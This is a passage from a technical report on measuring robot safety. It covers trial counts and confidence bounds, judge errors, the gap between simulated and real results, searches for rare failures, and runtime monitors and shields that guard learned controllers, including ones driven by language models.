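Every controller made 50 runs for each task and set of conditions. The researchers grouped the runs into bundles, each with one run per controller, in random order, from the same starting arrangement of objects. A change in the lighting during the day would therefore affect all the controllers about equally. Operators recreated each arrangement by moving the objects until the live camera picture matched a stored image. They did not know which controller they were testing, so their expectations could not influence when they ended a run or how they scored it.

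The study analysed about 1,800 physical runs and more than 47,000 simulated ones. Across all tasks combined, the fine-tuned networks beat the single-task networks, both in familiar conditions and with unfamiliar objects or workstations. In 13 comparisons of success rates on individual tasks with physical robots, the fine-tuned network was reliably better in six and reliably worse in none. The other seven showed no reliable difference, even with 50 runs each. The researchers corrected for comparing several controllers on a task but not for testing several tasks, so one of the six differences could be due to chance.

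The single-task network failed to set a breakfast tray in all 50 attempts, so its true success rate is probably below 5.8%. A network fine-tuned on only 15% of the demonstrations for that task completed more of the task than the single-task network trained on all of them. Across the study, fine-tuned networks needed three to five times less data to reach the same performance.

The table gives the results for two short tasks in familiar conditions, with Wilson intervals calculated from the 50 runs. The last column shows the same physical runs rescored to count only those that finished within the time limit the researchers used in simulation.

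| Task | Controller | Success rate | With simulation's time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiwi to centre of table | single-task | 44% (31–58%) | 20% |
| | many tasks, no fine-tuning | 20% (11–33%) | 4% |
| | fine-tuned | 82% (69–90%) | 70% |
| Mug right way up | single-task | 84% (71–92%) | 46% |
| | many tasks, no fine-tuning | 56% (42–69%) | 28% |
| | fine-tuned | 88% (76–94%) | 50% |

The 50 runs show a clear difference between the fine-tuned and single-task networks on the kiwi task, but not on the mug task, where either network could be better by several percentage points. Applying the time limit lowers the fine-tuned network's success rate on the mug task from 88% to 50%, so success rates are hard to interpret without the scoring rule.

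The study has limits that matter for safety claims. The researchers deliberately made the tasks hard, aiming for success rates around 50%, where differences show most clearly. The rates therefore compare the controllers but don't measure how reliable a product would be. The intervals apply only to the particular networks tested. Because training involves randomness, another network trained on the same data could do better or worse. After the trials, the team found that a coding error had scaled some of the training data incorrectly. They repeated only a smaller simulated test because redoing the physical trials would have cost too much.

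The Toyota team warns that "there is significant risk that many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise". Its own study supports the warning, since many of the effects it found would have gone undetected at the sample sizes robotics papers normally use.

### How many trials other papers run

Sample sizes are usually much smaller than 50. Abuelsamen surveyed 113 papers on learned control of robot hands, 89 of which included experiments on physical robots. Nineteen of those 89 never state how many trials they ran. Among the 39 that give a number of trials for each task or condition, the most common number is 10 and the median is 15. Papers have become somewhat more likely to state the number since 2025, but the number has not grown.

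*HAF-VLA* (October 2026) reports ten physical runs per method and task on humanoid robots. One success in ten gives an interval from 2% to 40%, and three in ten gives 11% to 60%, so ten runs hardly distinguish a controller that succeeds 10% of the time from one that succeeds 30% of the time. *HAF-VLA* cautions against reading its figures as significant differences. *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (October 2026) used 30 runs per task. On a gear-assembly task, its method succeeded 25 times (66.4–92.7%) and the next best 11 times (21.9–54.5%), a difference large enough to be convincing even with 30 runs.

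For a single success rate, Abuelsamen calculates how many trials it takes to reach a given precision in the worst case, when the rate is near 50%:

| Precision (percentage points) | ±20 | ±15 | ±10 | ±5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 21 | 39 | 93 | 381 |

Abuelsamen therefore proposes 100 physical trials for each rate a paper reports, and *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same number for simulated tests. At one minute per run, 100 trials take under two hours, but resetting the scene and repairing the robot can take longer than the runs. But 100 trials are far too few to show that failures are rare. Toyota's operators made nearly 2,700 physical runs, including some from earlier versions of the study. Even if all of these had tested one controller for one kind of failure, and none had failed, they would have been too few to support a claim that the failure rate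 is below 1 in 1,000, which needs 3,000 runs.

### When trials are not independent

All these formulas assume that each trial is drawn independently from the situations the robot will face. Suppose the delivery robot passes 50 trials with five members of staff as pedestrians, who take ten turns each and wear their own coat every time. If the detector's success depends entirely on the coat, the test contains only five independent results. The zero-failure formula then gives 1 − 0.05^(1/5), so the robot could fail with up to 45% of coats, compared with 5.8% if all 50 trials were independent.

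Real cases lie somewhere in between. Statisticians use a correlation ρ between trials that share an object or a person, and divide the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in each group. With groups of ten and ρ = 0.3, 50 trials count as about 14 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 20%. A developer cannot estimate ρ from a clean record, because there are no failures to show whether failures cluster, so it is safer to use 50 different people.

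*LEAF* (2026), a benchmark for robots controlled by language-model agents, partly accounts for this problem. It has 40 tasks with three versions each, and it treats the three versions of a task as one group when it compares two models. But its intervals for each model's success rate count all 120 versions as independent, so they may be too narrow. *LEAF* also shows why repeating one situation adds little information. When a new Claude Opus 5.5 agent retried a failed case with the same feedback, it got the same result as the previous attempt in 54 of 60 pairs. Some of those matches would occur by chance, but 60 new cases would have been more informative.

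The number of objects matters more than the number of runs if the claim is that a robot can handle objects it has never seen. Abuelsamen estimates that a precision of ±10 points requires about 93 different objects. Only 40 of the 113 papers state how many unseen objects they used, and half of those 40 papers used ten or fewer.

Reporting only the best of several results also invalidates the calculated limit on the failure rate. During training, developers save many versions of a network, called checkpoints. Suppose ten checkpoints each fail 6% of the time, and each goes through 50 trials. A given checkpoint has a 4.5% chance of completing all 50 without a failure, but the chance that at least one of the ten does so is 37%. A developer who releases that checkpoint and reports its 50 clean trials will claim a failure rate below 5.8%, when the true rate is 6%. Developers can avoid this error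 by choosing a checkpoint with one set of trials and measuring its failure rate with a new set.

A confidence bound covers only the conditions in which the trials were run, so daytime trials, however many there are, don't reduce the uncertainty about how a robot performs at dusk. The Colosseum, a mostly simulated benchmark that Abuelsamen describes, changed features of the scene one at a time and found that success rates fell by between a third and a half. With all the changes together, they fell by more than three quarters. A software update raises the same problem, because the earlier trials tested a different controller.

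### Mistakes by the success judge

A person or an automated system has to decide whether each run passed. In the Toyota study, people other than the original operators rescored about 27% of the physical runs. Their verdicts on success differed from the original ones in 2.31% of cases, and their answers to more detailed questions, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple, differed in 6.25%.

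A disagreement rate of 2.31% hardly affects a comparison between success rates of 44% and 82%, but it is a serious problem when measuring rare failures. Two people scoring 3,000 runs would disagree on about 69 of them, while a robot that fails once in 1,000 runs would fail only about three times. A collision may be easier to recognise than a badly placed kiwi, so scorers might disagree less often about safety violations, but a developer would have to measure this.

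Automatic judges make far more mistakes. Li and colleagues report results from FailBench, a 2026 test of thirteen detectors that use vision-language models to decide whether a robot completed its task. The best detector had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a detector recognises.

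A judge with a balanced accuracy of 0.77 can lower or raise the measured success rate, depending on how its errors divide between successes and failures. If a robot truly succeeds 80% of the time, a judge that recognises 77% of successes and 77% of failures would report a success rate of 66%. Another judge with the same balanced accuracy could recognise 99% of successes but only 55% of failures, and it would report 88%. The second judge is more dangerous because it approves almost half of all failures. Running more trials would only narrow the interval around the wrong success rate. A developer has to compare the judge's verdicts with careful human ones, on enough failed runs to measure how many failures the judge misses.

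Other errors come from the scoring rule. Li and colleagues also cite an analysis of failed runs in which about a quarter had a success condition that the instruction omitted or contradicted. In those runs, the robot may have done what it was told. One paper in Abuelsamen's survey measured how accurately a robot hand had turned an object when the controller registered the turn as complete, so the controller affected its own score. Another paper scored the same runs under two sets of tolerances, and the success rates differed by nearly 20 percentage points.

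### Unsafe runs in the failure count

A success rate does not distinguish a robot that drops a spoon from one that hits its operator. In Toyota's study, operators ended a run early if the robot behaved dangerously or got stuck, and neither of the two main measures, success and share of the task completed, separates these cases. A developer could not use those measures to bound the rate of dangerous behaviour.

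Nobody appears to have counted how many robotics papers record unsafe events separately. Abuelsamen's proposed reporting standard covers seven quantities, including robustness, the amount of computation and how far a simulated hand sinks into an object, but not unsafe events. Some papers do record them, including the safety benchmarks published in 2026. *RoboLab* automatically logs dropped objects, wrong objects grasped and unintended collisions, even when the robot still completes the task. *RoboLab*'s runs are simulated, but operators of physical robots could keep the same log with little extra work.

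Counting collisions separately makes trials more useful as safety evidence, because a success rate alone doesn't show how often the robot collided. He et al. recorded collisions in 8.0% of their 500 physical navigation trials. If the trials were independent, the Wilson interval for the collision rate is 5.9–10.7%.

### What trials include that models leave out

The best argument for physical trials is that they do not depend on anyone's understanding of the robot. The claim that the delivery robot never drives at a person rested on three statements, about the detector, the program and the brakes, and an engineer had to think of all three. A trial in which a person steps in front of the real robot tests all three together, along with anything the engineer forgot. Dust on the lens, a loose wheel and a delay between two computers all affect the results in proportion to how often they occur during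 the trials.

Models can be wrong by a wide margin. In Toyota's simulator, the fine-tuned network moved the kiwi to the centre of the table in 9% of runs. The same network succeeded in 82% of runs on the physical robot, or 70% under the simulator's time limit. The simulated robot often sat still at the start of a run, which the physical one hardly ever did, and the researchers have not fully explained the difference. Abuelsamen cites another controller that succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated runs and 47 of 50 physical ones.

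In both cases the simulator was too pessimistic, but simulators can also be too optimistic. One paper on robot hands found that a simulated grasp can score better when the fingers pass into the object, because the object is then trapped in the hand and cannot fall. Proofs are also weakest where contact is involved, so physical trials are especially valuable for robots that pick things up. Developers can get more from a limited number of trials by combining them with simulated runs.

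Even physical trials involve some modelling. Three thousand runs on new robots provide little evidence about robots whose brakes are two years old. A developer who wants to test what happens when a child runs into the robot's path will use a dummy on a rail, and someone has to decide what the dummy looks like, how fast it moves and when it appears.

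## Simulated trials and searches for rare failures

In a simulator, a developer can send a virtual child running into the delivery robot's path ten thousand times without hurting anyone. A computer that runs a hundred simulated one-minute deliveries at a time finishes 3,000 in half an hour. If none of them fails, the simulated robot probably fails less than once in 1,000 deliveries.

A result from simulated trials applies to the real robot only if the simulated camera images, friction, contact forces and delays affect the controller as the real ones do. Each situation must also come up as often as it does on the street, and the code that scores the runs must be correct. Li and colleagues describe a September 2026 audit that found 22 bugs in seven simulation benchmarks. One benchmark counted a bottle knocked off the table as placed in a bin. After the auditors' corrections, one method's success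 rate on a group of tasks rose from 0.4% to 53.2%, which moved it from last place to first.

### The same program in simulation and on the robot

In *ReSkill*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent write programs for eight tasks on a two-armed robot, such as nesting cups and sweeping a block into a dustpan. They rebuilt each scene in a physics simulator from one demonstration, let the agent develop its program there, and then froze the program. The programs succeeded in 72 of 80 simulated trials and 62 of 80 physical ones.

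Every task succeeded one or two fewer times out of ten on the robot than in simulation, and the two hardest tasks in simulation were also the hardest on the robot. The simulator was therefore good at predicting which tasks were difficult, but it underestimated how often the robot would fail. The failure rate more than doubled, from 10% in simulation to 22.5% on the robot. Six of the 18 physical failures came from perception, for example when reflections hid an object from the vision model. Eight happened during contact, as when the brush lost touch with the block. In the other four, the program moved on to its next stage too early or too late.

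Li, Feng and colleagues (*Agentic RSR*, 2026) rebuilt 18 scenes from video. Their programs solved 10 of the 18 tasks in simulation, and 8 of those 10 also succeeded on the real robot. With so few tasks, the exact 95% interval for the share of simulated successes that transfer to the real robot runs from 44% to 97%. For an older method, Code as Policies, they could only divide the real success rate (25.6%) by the simulated rate (50.0%). That ratio doesn't show whether success in simulation predicts success on the real robot, because the real and simulated successes may have come on different tasks.

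*RESET* (2026) reports results for four robots running programs developed in simulation:

| Robot | Simulated success | Physical success |
|---|---|---|
| xTrainer (two arms) | 97% | 73 of 80 (91%) |
| Dual-arm Franka | 96% | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| ARX LIFT2 | 80% | 61 of 80 (76%) |
| Unitree G1 (humanoid) | 84% | 13 of 40 (33%) |

A simulator that works well for three robots can thus be badly wrong about a fourth. The researchers also recreated the object layout from each physical trial in simulation and ran the same program. The simulated and physical outcomes matched in 95% of trials on the xTrainer and 90% on the ARX LIFT2. The ARX LIFT2 result is stronger evidence despite the lower figure, because a simulator that always predicted success would have been right in only 76% of trials on that robot, compared with 91% on the xTrainer.

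Simulated results transferred less well in *RoboBuilder* (2026), in which language-model agents design whole robots to cross obstacles. At the two easier levels, 127 (68%) of the 188 tries that had succeeded in simulation also succeeded with real machines.

### An endoscope controller that passed a replay

Replaying recorded data through a controller takes less work than simulating the controller, but it leaves out how the controller's actions change what happens next. In *EndoRSI*, Ng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent develop controllers that insert a motorised endoscope into an opening. One controller combined two existing skills. A tracking network bent the tip towards the opening, and a rule triggered a forward push once the network had predicted little bending four times in a row. When the agent replayed recordings through this controller, the rule triggered pushes more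 often in frames where the tip was well aimed, as intended.

When the controller drove the physical endoscope in a benchtop model, all 16 attempts ended in an emergency stop before completion. The first lunge typically came after 0.15 seconds.

The replay missed this because the next frame always comes from the recording, whatever the controller commands. The recordings did not show what happens after a sudden lunge, and the controller could not stop on contact. Ng and colleagues also found that a dummy controller that ignored the camera and repeated the previous recorded command matched the recordings better than their trained networks did. A low error on recorded data is therefore weak evidence that a controller can steer. A later controller, trained partly on failed physical attempts, succeeded in 17 of 21 attempts with no emergency stops.

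### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

If a simulator is wrong by a predictable amount, a developer can measure the error in a few real trials and use it to correct many simulated ones. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, developed this idea into a method called SureSim:

1. Draw n + N situations at random from those the robot will face.
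2. Recreate all of them in the simulator and record a simulated score f, between 0 and 1, for each.
3. Choose n of them at random, run those on the physical robot too, and record the real scores Y.
4. Average all the simulated scores, then add the average difference between the real and simulated scores in the n pairs.

As a formula, the estimate of the robot's real average score is

(1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ) + (1/(n + N)) Σ fᵢ

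where the first sum covers the n pairs and the second covers all n + N simulated results. Badithela and colleagues call the first term the rectifier. In one experiment, an arm trained to put a tomato on a plate had to pick up other toy kitchen items. With 60 pairs and 700 extra simulated objects, the real scores averaged 0.246 and their simulated partners 0.188, so the rectifier was 0.058. All the simulated scores together averaged 0.175, which gives a corrected estimate of 0.233.

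SureSim computes an interval with a version of the betting game described for sequential tests. It bets against each possible value of the average and discards a value when the bets turn £1 into £10. The values that remain form a 90% interval.

The interval is valid for any number of trials if the situations are drawn independently from the distribution the claim covers, the physical trials use a random subset of those situations, and the scores stay within known limits. An inaccurate simulator makes the interval wider but doesn't invalidate it.

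The experiments met the first condition only approximately. No library pairs thousands of real objects with digital copies, so the extra simulated objects came from a different collection. A second controller, π0, scored an average of 0.772 on these extra objects and 0.820 on the digital copies of the real ones. If the extra objects were harder to handle, SureSim's estimate would be too low for the real objects.

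SureSim reduced the number of physical trials needed by more than 25% for the first controller and more than 20% for π0. For the first controller, 60 real trials with simulation gave an interval about as narrow as 80 without it. More simulation could not reduce the number much further, because uncertainty in the rectifier depends on the number of real trials. For π0, extra simulations beyond about the first 500 barely narrowed the interval.

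Simulation helps only if the differences between real and simulated scores, Y − f, vary less than the real scores, Y. For the first controller, the variance was 0.054 for the differences and 0.104 for the real scores. In another test, π0 started from three easy positions and had an average real score of 0.983. The correlation between real and simulated scores was about −0.05, and the variance was 0.029 for the differences, about twice the 0.014 for the real scores. SureSim's intervals in that test were no narrower than those from physical trials alone.

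Simulation is seriously limited as evidence for safety claims when trials are simply pass or fail and failures are rare. It helps only if it disagrees with reality less often than the robot fails. A simulator that is wrong in 5% of trials can help measure a failure rate of 20%. For a robot that fails once in 1,000 trials, the simulator would have to be wrong in fewer than 1 in 1,000, and checking that would take thousands of physical trials.

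### Searching for a violation

In most random simulated deliveries, nothing goes wrong. A search for failures chooses which runs to simulate instead of sampling them at random. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) defines three tasks. Let x stand for everything the simulator can vary during a run, such as how a pedestrian moves and how noisy the sensors are, and let p(x) be the probability of x.

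- Falsification looks for any x that makes the robot break its rule.
- Most-likely failure analysis looks for the x with the highest p(x) among those that make the robot break its rule.
- Failure probability estimation calculates how likely it is that an x drawn from p makes the robot break its rule.

All three treat the robot's software as a black box, feeding it inputs and observing what it does, so they work even on networks far too large to verify by proof.

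Falsification works best when the search can measure how close each run came to a violation. Manganaris and colleagues describe signal temporal logic, which extends the temporal logic used earlier and scores each run with a number called its robustness. If the rule is "stay at least 0.5 metres from people while moving", a run in which the delivery robot passes someone at 1.9 metres has a robustness of 1.4. The search then makes the pedestrian step out slightly later or walk slightly faster, keeps the changes that lower the robustness, and stops when it falls below zero. That run is a counterexample in the simulator, but the developer still has to check whether the real robot does the same thing.

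The first counterexample may be very unlikely, such as a pedestrian who sprints, freezes and sprints back. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. At each step of the simulation, a reinforcement-learning program chooses the disturbances, such as the pedestrian's next movement or a sensor error. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) bases the program's reward on how probable those disturbances are and whether a failure has occurred. In the standard version, described in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), a run that ends without a failure also loses points according to how far it was from one. The highest-scoring run is then the failure produced by the most probable disturbances.

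*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, the family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. The tests found several categories of near mid-air collision, which the researchers reported to the development team. The results became part of the certification case for ACAS X.

These searches often find the same failure repeatedly. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) describes this as their main drawback, because the developer learns little about other ways the robot can fail or how often it fails overall.

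### Estimating a small probability

Counting rare failures in random runs takes a long time even in simulation. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) gives the example of a controller for the Go2 robot dog that fails about 3.6 times in 10,000 runs. A developer would need, on average, about 2,800 runs to see one failure and 280,000 to see a hundred.

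Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more common in the simulator and then corrects the estimated failure rate for the change. The simulator draws each situation x from a new distribution q instead of the original distribution p, and a failure in that situation has weight p(x)/q(x). The estimated failure rate is the sum of the failures' weights divided by the number of runs.

Suppose that 1% of the delivery robot's encounters involve someone in a dark coat at dusk. The developer raises this share to half and simulates 2,000 encounters:

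| Situation | Share on the street | Share in simulation | Weight | Runs | Failures | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark coat at dusk | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 1,000 | 60 | 1.2 |
| Anything else | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated failure rate is 1.2/2,000, or 0.06% of encounters. Random sampling would have produced about one failure in 2,000 runs and would need about 100,000 runs to match the precision of this estimate. The estimate assumes that dark coats at dusk make up 1% of encounters. If they make up 3%, the failure rate is about 0.18%.

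The usual formula gives a 95% interval of 0.045–0.075%, which is much too narrow. A single failure in the second row would count as 1.98 failures and raise the estimate from 0.06% to 0.16%. The 1,000 runs in that row produced no failures, but the true failure rate in those situations could still be as high as 0.30%, which would bring the total to about 0.36%. Importance sampling has reduced the uncertainty about the danger the developer already suspected, but not about other dangers.

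If q gives a situation zero probability, the estimate misses any failures in that situation. The Go2 study avoids this by mixing in a small share of other situations. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) derives bounds that hold for a finite number of runs and account for the spread of the weighted results. These bounds become loose when some weights are large. Long runs can have very large weights because a run's weight is the product of the weights of its steps. For example, fifty steps with a weight of 1.2 each give a total weight of about 9,100.

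*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) notes that estimating the probability of failure can also accomplish the other two tasks. The runs used for the estimate include failures, and the developer can pick out the most likely of them.

### When a search finds nothing

*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes the usual convention of counting a system as safe if a finite search finds no failure, but states that such a search does not formally prove the system correct. A search covers only the runs it tries, and a failure may lie between them. The stalled rolling-mill program, for example, skipped its finishing pass because of a difference of 15 nanometres.

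A guided search is particularly likely to miss a failure that comes without warning. If the pedestrian detector works perfectly with every coat except one, the robot stops at the same safe distance for all the other coats. The robustness is the same in all those trials, so it can't guide the search towards the coat that causes the failure.

A guided search that finds no failures can support a weaker claim than the same number of random runs without a failure. Three thousand random runs without a failure give a confidence bound on the simulated failure rate, but runs chosen by a search do not, because they are not a random sample from p. To judge how strong the evidence from such a search is, a developer can plant known faults in the robot's software and see how many the search finds.

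### The wall that 40 random runs missed

*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studies what happens when an important event is missing from the data used to approve a simulator. A language model writes a program, called a world model, that predicts what a machine will do next, and a planner uses the program to choose actions. In the main experiment, the machine is a simulated cart on a track, with a small reward on the left and a large one far to the right, behind a wall.

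The written description given to the language model left out the wall. The model also received data from 40 runs in which the cart moved at random, and the acceptance test required its program to reproduce every step of those runs to within a billionth. Only about 1.1% of random runs reach the wall, so a sample of 40 runs has about a 63% chance of missing it. In the experiment, 20 of 40 separate samples missed it.

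All 20 of those samples led to a program without a wall, and all 20 programs passed the test. The planner then drove the cart into the wall and kept pushing in every episode, because the program predicted that the cart would roll on to the large reward. With a handwritten program that lacked the wall, the planner scored 0.02 on average, compared with 17.77 with the correct model. The result was the same for all 15 samples that missed the hard stop on a pendulum.

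The language models were GPT-5.4 and a smaller version of it, and better ones now exist. A better model would not solve this problem, because data that include no contact with the wall contain no evidence of it. It could only guess, possibly wrongly, as in the four pendulum programs that included a second stop that did not exist. When the data did include contact with the wall or the pendulum's stop, the GPT-5.4 models wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts, but they wrote it in none of 156 attempts when the obstacle was a patch on a two-dimensional surface.

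Stricter matching doesn't help either. The test caught the missing wall equally often with a tolerance of a billionth and a tolerance of 0.3, because the program was exactly right everywhere else. One set of 40 random runs has a 63% chance of missing the wall. If the acceptance test used a second, independent set of 40, the chance that both sets miss it would be 40%.

Aguilar Martín also calculated for which states the acceptance test gives a guarantee. If a model's predictions change only gradually from one state to the next, agreement at the sampled states rules out an error as large as the missing wall at nearby states. Only 1.9% of the misled planner's queries to the model fell in the region where the test gave this guarantee. The random runs mostly stayed near the start, while the planner queried the model about states on the far right.

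A planner picks the route with the highest predicted reward, so it tends to pick routes whose reward is overestimated. The effect also depends on how far the planner searches. A second type of planner rarely considered routes beyond the wall and lost almost nothing. An acceptance test should therefore include the states that the planner will evaluate, which random driving may seldom reach.

### Compared with exhaustive checking

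Model checking and reachable-set calculations also cover the behaviours that a search would never try, but only in a model simple enough for the calculation. A simulator can include camera images, contact and the full learned controller. The methods therefore support different claims when they find no violation:

| Method | What it examines | What a clean result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random simulated runs | a sample of situations | an upper bound on the simulated failure rate |
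| SureSim | simulated runs and some matching real ones | an interval for the real average score |
| Falsification or adaptive stress testing | the runs the search chose | no numerical bound |
| Importance sampling | a sample with more dangerous situations | an upper bound on the simulated failure rate, often a loose one |
| Model checking or reachable sets | every behaviour of a simpler model | no violations in that model |

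Only SureSim's result concerns the physical robot directly, because it includes physical trials. Exhaustive checking of the accepted program would have proved that the cart can reach the large reward, so it would not have exposed the missing wall either.

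## Monitors and safety filters that act while the robot runs

A developer who cannot verify a large learned controller can put a small, verified guard between it and the motors. The guard checks each action the controller outputs and either lets it through or replaces it. A proof then has to cover only the guard and its model of the robot's motion. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) presents this as a practical complement to checks made before deployment.

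### Switching to a backup controller

Engineers first used the Simplex architecture to test new controllers on safety-critical machinery. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists its three parts: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches control between them.

The monitor has to know from which states the backup can still rescue the robot. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, worked this out for a wheeled robot designed to deliver parcels, which must stay within 1 metre of its planned path. The backup is a simple path-following rule. Before deployment, a reachable-set calculation finds a recovery region: positions and headings from which the backup provably brings the robot back to its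 path without ever straying more than 1 metre. This took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of the backup. As the robot drives, the monitor repeats these steps 20 times a second:

1. Predict the state that the proposed action would lead to.
2. If that state is in the recovery region, carry out the action.
3. If not, give control to the backup until the robot is close to its path again.

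When the backup takes over, the robot is in a state that passed the monitor's check one cycle earlier, so it can still recover. This holds whatever the learned controller does, provided that the robot starts inside the region, the monitor has the robot's correct position and heading, and the robot moves according to the equations.

To test the monitor, the researchers reversed the main controller's steering commands. In 4,000 simulated runs based on the same equations as the proof, the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres, although the monitor looked only one step ahead. The physical robot did much worse with the same setting when driving in circles. The table adds up the results for three versions of the backup and three circle sizes.

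| Look-ahead | Backup interventions | Violations of the 1-metre limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s (one step) | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The equations leave out wheel slip and motor delays. Looking further ahead makes up for this by triggering the backup earlier, but Jäger and colleagues determined how far ahead to look by experiment, not by proof. The evidence for the physical robot is therefore partly statistical. If the 70 interventions were independent, up to 4.2% of interventions could still end in a violation, at 95% confidence.

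In a final test, the monitor guarded a neural network that had learned to drive by imitating a person. The robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path in three runs on an urban track, and the monitor intervened briefly about once per run. The look-ahead was 0.6 seconds, between a setting that had failed and one that had passed. Three runs are too few to show that this setting is safe.

### Removing forbidden actions

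*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shield as a logical component that monitors the environment and blocks actions that would violate a formal safety rule. The learned controller still chooses among the remaining actions. Researchers developed shields mainly so that a program could learn by trial and error without doing damage.

To build a shield, a developer needs a model with a finite number of states. An algorithm marks every state in which the safety rule is broken. It then marks every state in which every available action could lead to a marked state, and repeats this step until it finds no more. The shield allows only actions that cannot lead to a marked state.

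Working backwards matters when rules can conflict. Suppose the delivery robot must not drive when a pedestrian is ahead and must not stand still in a cycle lane. If someone steps in front of it in the lane, every action breaks a rule. A shield that checked only the next action would let the robot get into this situation. The algorithm marks the situation as unsafe, so the shield keeps the robot out of the lane unless it can cross before anyone could step in front of it. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a shield non-blocking if every action it permits leads to a state where at least one action is still permitted, whatever the environment does.

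A shield's guarantee holds only if the model includes everything the environment can do and the shield has the correct current state. If the model of a pavement lets pedestrians appear anywhere at any moment, the shield will never let the robot cross. Limiting their walking speed in the model allows the robot to cross, but the guarantee then does not cover someone who runs.

### The smallest safe correction

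Wheel speeds and braking rates vary continuously, so a filter can adjust a command slightly instead of blocking it. A barrier-based filter uses a function B like the barrier certificates described earlier, which is zero or negative in safe states. It chooses the command u closest to the learned controller's command u_L that satisfies a limit on B:

minimise ‖u − u_L‖² subject to ∇B(x) · f(x, u) ≤ −αB(x)

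Unlike the earlier certificates, which never let B rise, this condition lets B rise while it is well below zero. B must rise more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes positive. A smaller α makes the filter intervene earlier.

For the delivery robot on the floor where it brakes at 1 metre per second squared, B is again v²/2 − d. If a is the robot's acceleration, the condition becomes

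a ≤ −1 + α(d − v²/2)/v

Suppose α is 1 per second and the robot is travelling at 1.5 metres per second. Commands take effect after 0.2 seconds, so the filter subtracts the 0.3 metres the robot will travel in that time from the current distance. The learned controller always proposes keeping the same speed. The table shows what happens when the guard first detects a person standing in the way at different distances.

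| Person first detected at | Highest acceleration allowed (m/s²) | Filter's response |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m | +0.72 | none yet |
| 2 m | −0.62 | brakes moderately |
| 1.425 m | −1.00 | brakes fully, and the robot stops just as it reaches the person |
| 1 m | −1.28, more than the brakes can deliver | brakes fully, but the robot hits the person at 0.92 m/s |
| never | no limit | none, and the robot hits the person at 1.5 m/s |

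The filter can prevent the collision only if it acts while the robot still has room to stop. If it relies on the same detector as the program and the detector misses the person, the filter has no distance to put into its formula.

The robot needs larger margins to allow for moving people and measurement errors. It takes 1.7 seconds to stop, and someone walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second covers 2.4 metres in that time. To stop before they meet, the robot must react when the person is 3.8 metres away. An error of up to 0.2 metres in the measured distance raises this to 4.0 metres. On the slippery floor, where the robot brakes at 0.6 metres per second squared, the required distance becomes 6.2 metres. A robot that reacts this early will often stop on a busy pavement.

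Jäger and colleagues note that several constraints together may leave a barrier filter with no permitted command, and that the filter can switch on and off rapidly near the edge of the safe set, which wears out motors. When B is hard to derive, developers can train a neural network to approximate the safe set, but Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Terminal Constraints*, warn that the guarantee no longer holds if the robot cannot always stay inside the learned set. They describe a method that avoids this problem by simulating the backup controller before every action to see whether it would reach a known safe state, but the simulation can take too long for a fast control loop.

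### Giving the guard its own sensor

A guard that does not depend on the learned detector can brake for pedestrians that the detector misses. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) uses lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and a geometric algorithm with a proven detection limit. If the learned driver misses an obstacle in its path, the guard brakes. The algorithm detects any obstacle at distance x that is at least kx + b tall, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. It detects low obstacles only at close range, which limits how fast the vehicle can safely go.

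In a simulated test, a learned driver repeated commands recorded on an empty road, as if it had failed to notice an obstacle in its lane. Without a guard, the car crashed in all ten runs. With a guard, it never crashed, but it never completed the route either, because each run ended when the car stopped.

The proof assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away. It would therefore not cover a pedestrian walking towards the delivery robot, and Bansal and colleagues leave crossing traffic as an open problem. The separate sensor would still help detect many people the camera misses, but some dark fabrics also reflect laser light poorly, so both sensors could miss someone in a dark coat.

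Bansal and colleagues also work out which learned information the guard can use. It can use the output of a lane detector that runs separately from the obstacle detector, but not anything the obstacle detector depends on, such as a shared image-processing step, because one fault could then disable both the obstacle detector and the guard.

### Blocking actions that a language model proposes

Guards can also check the plans and programs that language models write. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2024) describes a shield, the Safety Chip, for a robot whose actions GPT-4 chooses one at a time. GPT-4 also translates rules from English into temporal logic, and an expert can correct the formulas. Before each action, the chip works out which statements would become true, and it blocks the action if the rules could then no longer be satisfied. It also gives GPT-4 the reason,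 so that GPT-4 can choose a different action. For example, if the rule is to close the fridge after opening it, the chip lets the robot open the fridge but does not let it end the task until the fridge is closed.

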